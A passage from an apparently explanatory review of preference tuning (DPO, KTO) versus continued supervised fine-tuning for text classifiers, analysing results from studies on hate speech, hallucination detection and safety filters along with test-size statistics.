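| General knowledge | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| Following instructions | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Truthfulness | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| School mathematics | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

Continued SFT came within two points of DPO with freshly sampled answers on every benchmark, as the theorem predicts. On chat quality, SFT gained 23 points and DPO gained 25. On the other dataset, which has 4,603 prompts, the two methods differed by at most 0.6 points. DPO scored slightly higher in nine of the ten comparisons, which might be a real advantage or might be because SFT's learning rate was twice as high.

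Training with the fixed worst-rated answers did better than continued SFT on all five benchmarks, by 5.1 points on truthfulness and about 3 on knowledge and instructions. These scores suggest that the rejected answers can add something that continued SFT doesn't, although Pan and colleagues stress that the quality of the chosen answers matters most.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that continued SFT on the chosen answers lowered the starting model's score on every evaluation. DPO with the same chosen answers considerably improved mathematics and coding when the rejected answers came from a much weaker model. The starting model was apparently already too good to benefit from imitating the chosen answers, but it could still learn from the contrast between strong and weak answers.

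This explanation is hard to apply to classification. Imitating a chosen chat answer can make the model worse, because the model might have written a better one, but imitating a label can do so only if the label is wrong. Short answers, of which a one-word label is an extreme case, also leave less to contrast. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compares DPO with SFT on models that process images as well as text. DPO still did better than SFT when the dataset included only examples with chosen answers of fewer than 30 words, but its advantage shrank.

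Adding a rationale makes the answers longer, so chosen and rejected answers have more text to contrast. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a system that detects polarising posts. The English test set has 1,452 posts. A model trained by SFT to give a rationale with its label had a macro-F1 of 0.771, which rose to 0.789 after DPO. SFT on labels alone reached 0.781. The team did not test continued SFT, so they can't tell whether the gain of 0.018 came from the rejected answers or from extra training on writing rationales.

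### How many test items a comparison needs

Many of these differences are one or two points, and a small test can't measure them reliably. If two models label the same messages, only those on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose this happens on a fraction d of n messages. When the true difference is small, its standard error is approximately

standard error = √(d / n)

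With 200 messages and d at 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 / 200), or 2.24 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, either way. If DPO scored 2 points higher than SFT, the interval would run from −2.4 to +6.4 points.

In the same example, the models disagree on 20 messages. If DPO is right on 12 of them and SFT on 8, DPO is 2 points ahead, but that difference is not significant by McNemar's test. For a P value below 0.05, DPO would have to be right on at least 15 of the 20, which would put it 5 points ahead. For a P value below 0.01, the threshold that Savage and colleagues used, it would have to be right on at least 17, a lead of 7 points.

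A study also needs a good chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test would find the difference in four out of five repetitions of the study. For a true difference δ, the required number of messages is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where 0.84 is the extra number of standard errors needed for 80% power. With d at 10% and δ at 2 points, n is 7.84 × 0.1 / 0.0004, or about 2,000 messages. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take four times as many.

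The table applies the same calculation to the test sizes in several studies. It assumes that, on 10% of items in each study, exactly one model is right, which is only a rough guide.

| Study | Test items | 95% interval, in points | Difference detectable with 80% power, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues (triage) | 200 | ±4.4 | 6.3 |
| Mahajan and Rangaswamy | 987 | ±2.0 | 2.8 |
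| *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* | 1,452 | ±1.6 | 2.3 |
| Loftus and colleagues | 3,845 | ±1.0 | 1.4 |
| Feng and Yang | 40,430 | ±0.3 | 0.4 |

The drop of 1.1 points in extreme speech classification is well within this margin, so it is weak evidence that DPO does harm. That study reports macro-F1, which usually varies more than accuracy because it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The preference-tuned model's accuracy on hateful words rose by 3.3 points, which is too much to attribute to the choice of sentences. The general SFT model's gain of 0.2 points could easily be chance. The 0.18-point difference in paraphrase detection could also easily be chance, unless the two models disagreed on far fewer than 10% of the pairs.

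These intervals account for the choice of test items but not for randomness in training. The same method can produce different models when the order of the examples changes, and only repeated training runs show how much they differ. Gupta and Gupta trained their main models four times each. On average, SFT with conflicting passages beat its matched control by 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 5.5 across the runs. A triage study would need several runs each of DPO and continued SFT, and about 2,000 test messages, to attribute a two-point gain to DPO.

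## How the choice of rejected answer changes the result

Extra training doesn't explain every gain from DPO. In Pan and colleagues' chat experiments, rejecting the worst-rated answers seems to have produced a gain that continued SFT did not. When training a classifier, a developer can reject a random wrong label, a wrong label that a careful reader might choose, or a wrong label with a rationale supporting it.

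### What a rejected answer can add

A random wrong label, like those that Xie and colleagues used, adds no information about the text. When there are more than two labels, a plausible wrong label can add some. For example, if the correct label for a story about a software company's profits is "Business", rejecting "Technology" records which mistake is likely, whereas rejecting "Sports" adds almost no information.

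The choice of rejected answer adds new information only if it comes from outside the model, as with a wrong label that a second human reader chose. If the model picks its own most likely mistake, training on it mostly repeats what SFT does. Similarly, DPO with a small β nearly reduces to SFT when the model samples its own rejected answers.

A rejected answer that includes a rationale can give the model more to learn from than a wrong label alone. For example, the earlier message "My fever after surgery is gone, can I shower now?" isn't urgent, and a rejected answer might be "The patient had surgery and mentions a fever, which suggests infection. Urgent." DPO makes the faulty step from the word "fever" to the label less likely, whereas with only a flipped label it would penalise just the conclusion.

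When each answer gives a rationale before its label, the margin covers both, and the rationale can account for most of it. Once the model has written that the message suggests infection, "urgent" is almost certain to follow. If each label has a probability of 0.98 after its own rationale, the labels' contributions cancel and the gap between the two answers comes entirely from the rationales. Training then mostly changes which explanation the model starts to write. If the wrong rationales are longer or vaguer than the right ones, the model can reduce the loss by avoiding that style, without getting better at judging messages.

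### Random and plausible wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret compared three sources of wrong answers in their experiment on school science questions. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the wrong answer could be another option for the same question ("salt water"), an answer to a different science question ("reduce the energy requirements"), or a phrase from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano"). The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more accurate the model became. Even the unrelated phrases raised accuracy from 66% with SFT alone to 70%, while wrong options from the same question raised it to 81%. About a quarter of the gain over SFT therefore didn't require wrong answers related to the question.

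Their method compares two separately trained models, so DPO may respond differently. DPO could widen the margin by making "is playing the piano" even less likely, which would not help the model distinguish "table salt" from "salt water".

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, blame poor DPO results on medical exam questions on choosing rejected answers at random. They trained three small models on MedQA, removed the answer letters so the models had to write out the answer, and drew each rejected answer at random from the three wrong options. The table gives what they call exact match on 500 test questions.

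| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.775 | 0.630 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.405 | 0.570 | 0.640 |

DPO did worse than SFT on the two models that started out stronger, and better on the weakest. Tanna and Jindal suggest that training against an arbitrary wrong answer does little for a model that already performs well on the subject, but can still help a less certain one. They didn't train on near-miss answers for comparison, so the explanation is untested. It also doesn't easily explain the clinical reasoning results of Savage and colleagues, who drew their rejected answers from the same exam in the same way but found that DPO improved on SFT by seven or eight points in both models. One possible reason for the difference is that Savage and colleagues ran DPO after SFT, whereas Tanna and Jindal don't report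 whether their DPO runs started from the SFT models.

Training settings may also matter. In the two models where DPO did worse than SFT, the DPO loss fell close to zero around step 400 and then rose to a plateau. Qwen's lowest loss was 0.030, which at a β of 0.1 means a margin of about 35, so the model had separated those training pairs almost completely. This fits the idea that the pairs were too easy, but a learning rate that was too high could produce a similar curve. Qwen's DPO learning rate was twice its SFT rate, while Xie and colleagues used a DPO rate half their SFT rate.

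The scores need some care because "exact match" probably counts any response that contains the correct answer. Exact match normally requires the model to reproduce the correct answer word for word, which would also give a perfect score for word overlap. Average word overlap should therefore be at least as high as exact match, but for Phi-3-mini after SFT it was 0.145, against an exact match of 0.680. On word overlap, DPO was slightly below SFT even for Llama. Tanna and Jindal also ran DPO only once per model.

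### How plausible rejected labels can bias a classifier

A developer who always rejects the most plausible wrong label can bias the model. Suppose a classifier sorts posts into hate, offensive and normal, and cannot distinguish between 100 of them. The correct label is "hate" for 60 of these posts and "offensive" for the other 40. If the developer picks each rejected label at random from the two wrong ones, about 30 pairs will have "hate" as the chosen label and "offensive" as the rejected one, and about 20 will have the reverse. The best DPO solution then ranks "hate" first, if the reference model gives the two labels equal probability.

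Now suppose the developer thinks that people often mistake offensive posts for hate, and so always rejects "hate" for offensive posts. For hateful posts, the developer still draws the rejected label at random. "Hate" is still preferred to "offensive" in 30 pairs, but "offensive" is preferred to "hate" in 40. The best DPO solution labels all 100 posts offensive and gets 60 wrong, although every pair in the training data is correct. SFT on the same posts would favour "hate", because it uses only the correct labels.

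To avoid this, the developer can reject "hate" for some fraction of offensive posts and "offensive" for the same fraction of hateful posts. Alternatively, the developer can reject every wrong label for every post, which also removes the need to guess which mistakes are plausible.

### Wrong labels with rationales

Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, pair each correct label with every wrong one and have the model write a rationale for each. They wanted a content moderation system that explains its decisions and needs few labelled examples. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, on three tasks:

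- HateXplain has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, labelled hate, offensive or normal.
- Latent Hate has 19,112 tweets, labelled explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate.
- Implicit Hate takes 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets and sorts them into six kinds, such as irony, threats and stereotypes.

The team first trained both models with SFT on HateCOT, a broad collection of toxic posts with labels and explanations. They then ran another round on 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 posts per label from the task itself, with explanations from an earlier project. This few-shot SFT model is the baseline for DPO.

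The preference data came from giving the model a post, one label and that label's definition, and asking it to explain step by step why the label was right. This was repeated for every label, correct or wrong, relying on the model's tendency to go along with whatever the prompt suggests. With three labels, 100 posts yield 300 rationales, 100 for correct labels and 200 for wrong ones. Each wrong rationale is paired with the correct rationale for the same post, so there are 200 DPO pairs and each correct rationale appears twice. In general, n posts with L labels give n × (L − 1) pairs. With the six labels of Implicit Hate, 100 posts would give 500 pairs.

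A model asked to explain a given label sometimes gives a different one. When the team asked both models to explain the correct label for 384 HateXplain posts, the models' labels didn't match for 42 of them. If the same happens with wrong labels and nobody filters the output, some rejected answers could end in the correct label, and DPO would make that label less likely.

DPO usually improved on the few-shot baseline. The largest relative gains in macro-F1 were 14.5% for Llama (from about 0.55 to 0.63), on HateXplain with 128 posts per label, and 25% for T5, on Implicit Hate with 64. With 256 posts per label, Llama's macro-F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.58 to 0.64. The exceptions among the smaller training sets were T5 on Latent Hate with 16 posts per label, which lost 2.1%, and two other combinations of model and task, which showed no change.

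The team also trained on subsets of the pairs from the 256-post sets. Some subsets kept every pair for fewer posts, while others spread the same number of pairs over more posts. Neither method was clearly better, and larger subsets came closer to the full gain. Training on every wrong rationale for a post therefore doesn't seem essential.

### What the SMARTER baselines leave open

Nghiem and colleagues also trained both models with SFT on all the training data, using labels without rationales. The table compares the macro-F1 of these SFT models with that of the models trained with DPO on 256 posts per label, which is 6% of the training data for HateXplain, 7% for Latent Hate and 57% for the much smaller Implicit Hate.

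| Task | Llama, few-shot then DPO | Llama, labels only, all data | T5, few-shot then DPO | T5, labels only, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Latent Hate | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Ordinary SFT on all the labels gave clearly better results on two of the three tasks. A developer who already has 12,000 labelled posts would do better to train on all of them than to create rationales for 768.

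The Latent Hate result is surprising, but the comparison changes several things at once. The models trained on all the data had no rationales, apparently no SFT on HateCOT, and no DPO. The mix of labels may also have differed. The few-shot training sets had equal numbers of posts per label, and the team aimed for the same balance in the test set. If the full training set kept its original mix, SFT would have taught the models to choose rare labels less often, which lowers macro-F1 on a balanced test. ModernBERT, a small model made for tasks like classification, also scored 0.61 when trained on all the data. That three quite different models scored 0.61 or 0.62 suggests the cause is something in the data rather than a weakness of SFT in one model.

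The few-shot comparison is closer to a test of DPO, but the DPO models were trained on text that the SFT baseline was not. The SFT models were trained on the earlier project's explanations, and the DPO models were then trained on new rationales as well, including a model-written one for every correct label. The team didn't continue SFT on those correct rationales, so the gain could come from them, from the wrong rationales or from the additional training.

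A second experiment in *SMARTER* comes closer to separating these. The team started with a T5 model already trained with DPO on 128 posts per label, then trained it on Llama's rationales for another 128. One version used SFT on the correct rationales, and another used SFT followed by DPO with the wrong ones.

| T5 macro-F1 | Before | SFT on Llama's rationales | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
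| Latent Hate | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Here both versions trained on correct rationales from Llama, and DPO still added between 0.02 and 0.07. This is better evidence that the wrong rationales helped, although the DPO version again had more training. The result didn't hold when Llama trained on T5's rationales, where adding DPO to SFT helped slightly on two tasks and hurt slightly on Latent Hate.

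### The same wrong answers without pairs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on good and bad answers without pairing them. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for feedback such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which is easier to collect than comparisons. They named it after two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For a single answer, let

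r = log [p(answer) in the trained model / p(answer) in the reference model]

and let z be an estimate of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model overall. The loss is then

for a good answer: λ(good) × [1 − σ(β × (r − z))]

for a bad answer: λ(bad) × [1 − σ(β × (z − r))]

where the two λ values are weights that the developer sets. In DPO, the margin is the value of r for the chosen answer minus its value for the rejected one. KTO instead compares each answer with the common baseline z, so a bad answer needs no good partner. In *SMARTER*, 100 posts with three labels give 300 KTO examples.

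Nghiem and colleagues tried KTO on Llama with 256 posts per label. It made little difference on HateXplain, and on the other two tasks macro-F1 fell below the few-shot SFT baseline. They suggest that DPO's direct contrast between a right and a wrong rationale lets the model learn from its mistakes, while KTO's separate judgements give too weak a signal when labels are close in meaning. The two methods differed in more than pairing, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

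One difference is the balance between good and bad answers. At the start of training, every r and z is zero. Write G for the direction of change that makes an answer more likely. From the two loss formulas, the first update for a post with one correct and two wrong rationales is proportional to

DPO: (β / 2) × [2 × G(correct) − G(wrong 1) − G(wrong 2)]

KTO: (β / 4) × [G(correct) − G(wrong 1) − G(wrong 2)]

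With three labels, DPO pairs the correct rationale with each of the two wrong ones. It raises the correct rationale's probability twice and lowers each wrong one's once, so the updates to any opening words that all three share cancel out. KTO with equal weights raises the correct rationale's probability only once but still lowers both wrong ones, so the shared opening becomes less likely. The imbalance is worse with six labels, because there are five wrong rationales for every correct one.

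Setting λ(good) to 2 in the three-label case makes the KTO update exactly half the DPO update, so at the start of training, pairing doesn't change the direction of learning once the weights are right. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a similar correction, with weights chosen so that good answers count for between 1 and 1.5 times as much as bad ones in total. That means a λ(good) of 2 to 3 for three labels and 5 to 7.5 for six. Nghiem and colleagues mention no such adjustment. The imbalance can't be the only cause, though, because HateXplain and Latent Hate both have three labels and performance fell only on Latent Hate.

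*SMARTER* also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for KTO, and rates 20 to 200 times higher for DPO on the same model and tasks. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate two to ten times that of DPO, and suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The low rate could explain why KTO barely changed the HateXplain score, though it doesn't explain the losses elsewhere. The *SMARTER* team tuned its settings on validation posts, so it may have tried higher rates for KTO and found them worse.

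Other experiments suggest that pairing isn't generally necessary. Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Input Guardrails*, trained four models to detect malicious prompts and explain their verdicts. They used 400 training prompts, half of them malicious, and about 6,800 test prompts. After SFT, both DPO and KTO brought marginal further gains, and KTO was slightly ahead on three of the four models. Good and bad answers are easier to keep in balance when there are only two verdicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the pairs from a chat dataset by keeping only one answer per prompt. This cut the training data by 72%, yet KTO's outputs beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs.

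Rerunning KTO on the hate-speech tasks with adjusted weights and a higher learning rate would show whether the missing pairs were the problem.

### Easy and hard hallucinations

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, ask whether the difficulty of the rejected answers matters. In their task, hallucination detection, a model reads a question, background text and an answer, then decides whether the answer is true or made up. They trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 17,000 pairs from two collections of deliberately convincing false answers, MedHallu (medicine) and HaluEval (general topics). In each pair, the true answer was chosen and the false one rejected, so the pairs contrast whole answers instead of the verdicts "true" and "made up".

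The team ranked the false answers by difficulty using MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model that estimates the probability that a text supports a claim. A false answer with a high score is hard to spot because the background text seems to support it. They dropped false answers that scored below 0.25, sorted the rest from low to high, and trained in that order. The table compares the F1 scores from this method with those from random sampling.

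| Model | MedHallu, random | MedHallu, easy to hard | HaluEval, random | HaluEval, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.528 | 0.664 | 0.446 | 0.611 |
| 3B | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.753 |

The gains for the 1B model are large but misleading. On a test with equal numbers of true and false answers, a model that labels every answer as made up has an F1 of 0.667. The 1B model's F1 on MedHallu was 0.664, with an accuracy of 52.7%, and its accuracy on HaluEval was 46.8%, below chance. Its precision and F1 imply that it labelled roughly nine in ten answers as made up. Training had mostly made it more likely to give that label, much as Llama became more likely to choose "physician" in the triage study.

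The 3B result is more reliable, with accuracies of 78.2% and 76.7%. On HaluEval, however, the untrained 3B model already had an F1 of 0.726. DPO with random sampling lowered this to 0.631, and the easy-to-hard order raised it only slightly above 0.726.

It isn't clear whether the random runs also left out the weakest false answers, but leaving them out had a small effect. When the team kept all the false answers and still trained from easy to hard, the 3B model scored 0.743 and 0.744, well above the random runs. Dropping the hardest false answers, those with scores above 0.75, lowered F1 more, from 0.759 to 0.696 on MedHallu and from 0.753 to 0.728 on HaluEval. Both the order and the hard examples therefore seem to matter. The team didn't test a hard-to-easy order, which would show whether easy examples need to come first or whether any consistent order would work.

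In another comparison, the rejected answers were ordinary mistakes that a language model had made on the same questions. The 3B model's accuracy on MedHallu was 71.7% after training with these mistakes and 78.2% after training with the curated false answers. Its F1 score was 0.691 with the ordinary mistakes. With the curated answers, it is 0.729 in one part of the paper and 0.759 in another. The higher value fits the reported precision and accuracy better if half the test answers are false.

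All the trained models in *Teaching with Lies* used DPO, and none was trained with SFT on the same data for comparison. The experiments therefore show that the choice and order of rejected answers can change the result, but they don't show that DPO beats SFT.

### Plausible mistakes and good answers

Pan and colleagues reached a very different conclusion with chat answers. They used a reward model to rate five answers to each prompt, always used the highest-rated one as the chosen answer, and varied the quality of the rejected answer. The table shows the results on the larger of their two datasets.

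| Rejected answer | Chat quality | General knowledge | Following instructions | Truthfulness | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Middle | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Second worst | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The worst rejected answers gave the best result on four of the five benchmarks, so hard rejected answers (the first row) are not always better. Scores on three benchmarks improved steadily as the rejected answers got worse. The smaller dataset showed no such pattern, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected answer has no consistent effect.

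The quality of the chosen answer mattered far more than that of the rejected answer. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer from second worst to best raised chat quality from 25.8 to 36.5. In a separate test with identical chosen answers, a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected answers added only 0.8 or 1.4 points.

They explain this with a formula for the best DPO solution, which holds when the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws:

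p(answer) ∝ p(answer in reference model) × [share among chosen / share among rejected]^(1/β)

An answer that is very rare among the chosen ones gets a probability near zero whether it makes up 10% or 40% of the rejected ones. Changing which bad answers the developer rejects may therefore barely change the best solution. The same applies to a text with an obvious label, because each wrong label is almost never chosen. The choice of rejected label matters more for ambiguous texts, like the 100 posts in the earlier example, where two labels are both often correct.

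Mathematical reasoning gives the opposite result to chat. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write solutions that look sound but reach the wrong answer. In one example, their reward model scored such a solution at 3.34, slightly above the correct solution's 3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13. They ran DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning, using each model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. For all three models, using the convincing wrong solutions as rejected answers gave the highest average over seven benchmarks. No other kind of rejected answer improved on reinforcement learning every time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average gain was 2.03%.

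The two findings may be compatible, because "hard" means different things in them. The second-best answer to a chat prompt is usually good, so using it as the rejected answer makes DPO lower the probability of useful text. In mathematics, a convincing wrong solution is still wrong. Classification is closer to mathematics, provided that the labels are reliable, because a plausible wrong label is also still wrong. If a text could reasonably have either of two labels, however, the most plausible "wrong" label may be as good as the chosen one, and rejecting it is similar to rejecting the second-best chat answer.

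A one-word label also leaves no room to improve the chosen answer, and improving it was the most effective change in the chat experiments. A rationale can be improved, so when T5 did better after training on Llama's rationales, better explanations of the correct labels may have helped as much as more convincing arguments for the wrong ones.

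## Training classifiers on their own mistakes

In the *SMARTER* experiments on hate speech, the wrong rationales came from asking a model to argue for a label in the prompt. A developer can instead let the model answer freely and collect the mistakes it makes. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model with SFT on the labelled examples.
2. Have the model answer each training example several times.
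3. Check the label in each answer, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for the same text.
4. Run DPO on the pairs, with the SFT model as the reference.

In step 2 the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answers vary. Suppose a triage model answers the message "My fever after surgery is gone, can I shower now?" five times. Three answers mention that the fever has passed and end in "nonurgent". The other two mention the fever, then infection, and end in "urgent". A preference pair can use any of the three correct answers as the chosen one and either of the two wrong answers as the rejected one.

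### Which examples give pairs

A text gives a pair only if the model's answers to it disagree. If each answer is right with probability p and the developer draws k of them, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong is

chance of a mixed result = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

The table shows what happens with three samples.

| Chance that one answer is right | All three right | Mixed | All three wrong |
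|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 48% | 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 48% | 51% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

The method therefore concentrates on texts that the model labels correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. But three samples sort the texts only roughly, because a model that is right about a text half the time will get all three answers wrong one time in eight.

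Many training examples give no pair. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, trained a model to answer yes or no to whether an AI agent's last tap or swipe on a phone was a valid step. They sampled five answers for each of 880 examples and got 559 usable pairs.

Sampling adds little when the answer is a single word. Suppose a model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.6 and "nonurgent" 0.4 for an urgent message. Its samples will disagree, but software that takes the more probable label already classifies the message correctly. The rejected answer is also the other label, as in a flipped-label pair. Sampling does change how much each text affects training. SFT makes its largest updates on texts where the correct label has a very low probability. If that probability is 0.02, three samples are all wrong 94% of the time, so the text usually gives no pair.

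Sampling is more useful when the model writes a rationale before the label. The label then depends on which explanation the model happens to start, so the model can get a text wrong on one attempt and right on another. DPO can make the better explanation more likely, which is a reason to use it on texts that the model gets right only sometimes.

### When every answer is wrong

If the model never classifies a text correctly, none of its own answers can serve as the chosen one. The dataset supplies the correct label, which is enough for a flipped-label pair, but usually no rationale. A stronger model could write the rationale, but the chosen and rejected answers would then come from different models, and DPO could widen the margin between them by favouring the stronger model's style.

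*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) compares sources of chosen answers for factual questions. When the model had written both answers in each pair, DPO improved the overall result by 2.2 points in one setting and 5.0 in another. When the chosen answers came from the dataset and only the rejected ones from the model, DPO lowered it by 21.6 points.

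SFT doesn't need a correct sample from the model. It can raise the probability of an explanation that the model would never have written, and it uses no rejected answer, so the model can't learn a difference in style between chosen and rejected answers. A developer can therefore use DPO for texts with both correct and wrong answers, and SFT for texts with only wrong ones.

### DT-Guard

Liu, Miao and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group built DT-Guard this way. Their safety filter, based on Qwen3-4B, reads a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply and labels the intent behind it, its risk category, and whether it is safe, unsafe or borderline.

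The training set has 811,897 examples from existing safety datasets. A larger model, GLM-5.1, wrote a rationale and labels for each one. When its verdict differed from the original label, GLM-5.1 judged the text three more times. If those verdicts were unanimous, an expert checked the label change. If they were split, the text was labelled borderline.

The first round of SFT used some answers with rationales and some without. In use, the filter gives only labels, which makes it faster. Training on labels alone gave an average F1 of 0.856, and adding a rationale to every answer lowered it to 0.828. The best mixture, with rationales for all borderline texts and half of the others, reached 0.860.

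The team then sampled three answers for each training text and sorted the texts by how many answers were correct. Texts with no correct answers ("failed") went through more SFT with rationales, and texts with one or two ("unstable") supplied the DPO pairs. The table gives the average F1 on ten prompt benchmarks, the average F1 on seven reply benchmarks, and the mean of the two.

| Training so far | Prompts | Replies | Mean |
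|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Then SFT on failed texts | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| Then DPO on unstable texts | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

DPO improved results more than three times as much as the extra SFT did. It raised the score on 13 of the 17 benchmarks, left three unchanged and lowered one. Nearly all of the improvement on prompts came from five benchmarks, which appear below with the one where the score fell.

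| Prompt benchmark | First SFT | SFT on failed texts | DPO on unstable texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |
| Sorry-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| S-Eval | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.943 |
| Aegis | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.915 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.803 | 0.798 | 0.790 |

XSTest includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Sorry-Bench contains only requests that a filter ought to flag, so false alarms are impossible and F1 depends only on recall. Its three scores correspond to catching about 54%, 69% and 73% of the requests. SFT on the failed texts raised the Sorry-Bench score and lowered the XSTest score, which would happen if the filter had simply become more likely to answer "unsafe". DPO then raised both scores. A change in the filter's tendency to answer "unsafe" can't do that alone,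 so the filter probably got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

However, some of DPO's gain was a recovery of earlier losses in performance. Scores on XSTest and ToxicChat both ended slightly below their levels after the first SFT. On Sorry-Bench and S-Eval, an earlier version of the filter, trained without intent labels or rationales, had already scored 0.816 and 0.907. The 0.008 drop on OpenAI Moderation is small enough to be chance.

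### The control that DT-Guard lacks

Liu, Miao and colleagues did not try continued SFT on the unstable texts, so extra training on difficult examples might explain some of DPO's gain. The closest control would be SFT on the correct answers from the same pairs.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) includes this control on arithmetic problems, excluding those the model never solved. DPO's accuracy on a single attempt was 4.8% higher than that of SFT on the correct answers. But the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 11% lower, so DPO had made the model's answers more consistent but less varied. Single-attempt accuracy matters more for a classifier, because it gives only one answer.

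That DPO run also benefited from having the model judge the quality of its correct answers when the team formed the pairs. When the team paired correct and incorrect answers at random, accuracy on a single attempt was 5.4% lower, about level with SFT. DT-Guard's pairs resemble the random ones because its team chose them by label alone.

SFT on a model's own correct answers can also prepare it for DPO. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model initially scored 31.0%, then 37.1% after DPO alone and 42.8% after SFT followed by DPO. Almost half of the total gain depended on the SFT step. A 27-billion-parameter model began at 79.0% and reached 78.8% with DPO alone and 79.6% with both, so there was little room for improvement. It also yielded fewer than half as many preference pairs as the smaller model.

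*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* shows how much longer SFT can affect classification results. Three passes of SFT gave a macro-F1 of 0.771 for detecting polarising posts with a rationale, and ten passes raised it to 0.780. The team then ran DPO from the ten-pass model and reached 0.789. DPO therefore added 0.009, half of the 0.018 gain over the three-pass model.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Polarising posts missed | False alarms |
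|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes of SFT | 0.780 | 158 | 137 |
| Then DPO, 330 pairs | 0.789 | 132 | 155 |
| Then DPO, 721 pairs | 0.764 | 64 | 274 |

With 330 pairs, DPO reduced total errors by eight across 1,452 posts. It mainly made the model more likely to label a post polarising, and the larger, unfiltered set of pairs increased this tendency much more. By the bell-curve estimate, polarising and non-polarising posts were 1.6 or 1.7 standard deviations apart in all three models.

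To obtain both correct and incorrect answers for a post, even when free sampling gave no correct ones, the team used one prompt that encouraged the polarising label and one that discouraged it. The resulting pairs contained rationales, and training on them cut macro-F1 from 0.781 to 0.699 for a model that had learned to give labels alone. Pairs therefore need to be in the format the model already uses.

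### GuardReasoner

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested training on sampled mistakes with models of three sizes. Its safety filter predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request. Unlike DT-Guard, the filter writes its rationale during use as well as during training.

For SFT, they used 127,544 examples from four safety collections, with rationales that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the correct labels. They then sampled several answers per example, kept the examples that had both correct and incorrect answers, and drew one of each at random. Each example's weight in the loss ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, with higher weights for examples that had more wrong answers.

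One version of DPO used only the model's own answers. Another added answers from three further models, each trained with SFT on a different part of the data. This second version had 23,000 pairs for the smallest model and 14,000 to 15,000 for the larger models. The table gives F1 averaged over the three tasks, which together cover 13 benchmarks.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels only, best version | 74.71 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
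| SFT with rationales | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| Then DPO, pairs from the model itself | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| Then DPO, pairs from several models | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

Rationales raised F1 by four to eight points. DPO on the model's own mistakes then added 0.2 to 0.5 points, and preference pairs from several models brought the gain to between 0.7 and 1.0. Larger models did not benefit more than the smallest one.

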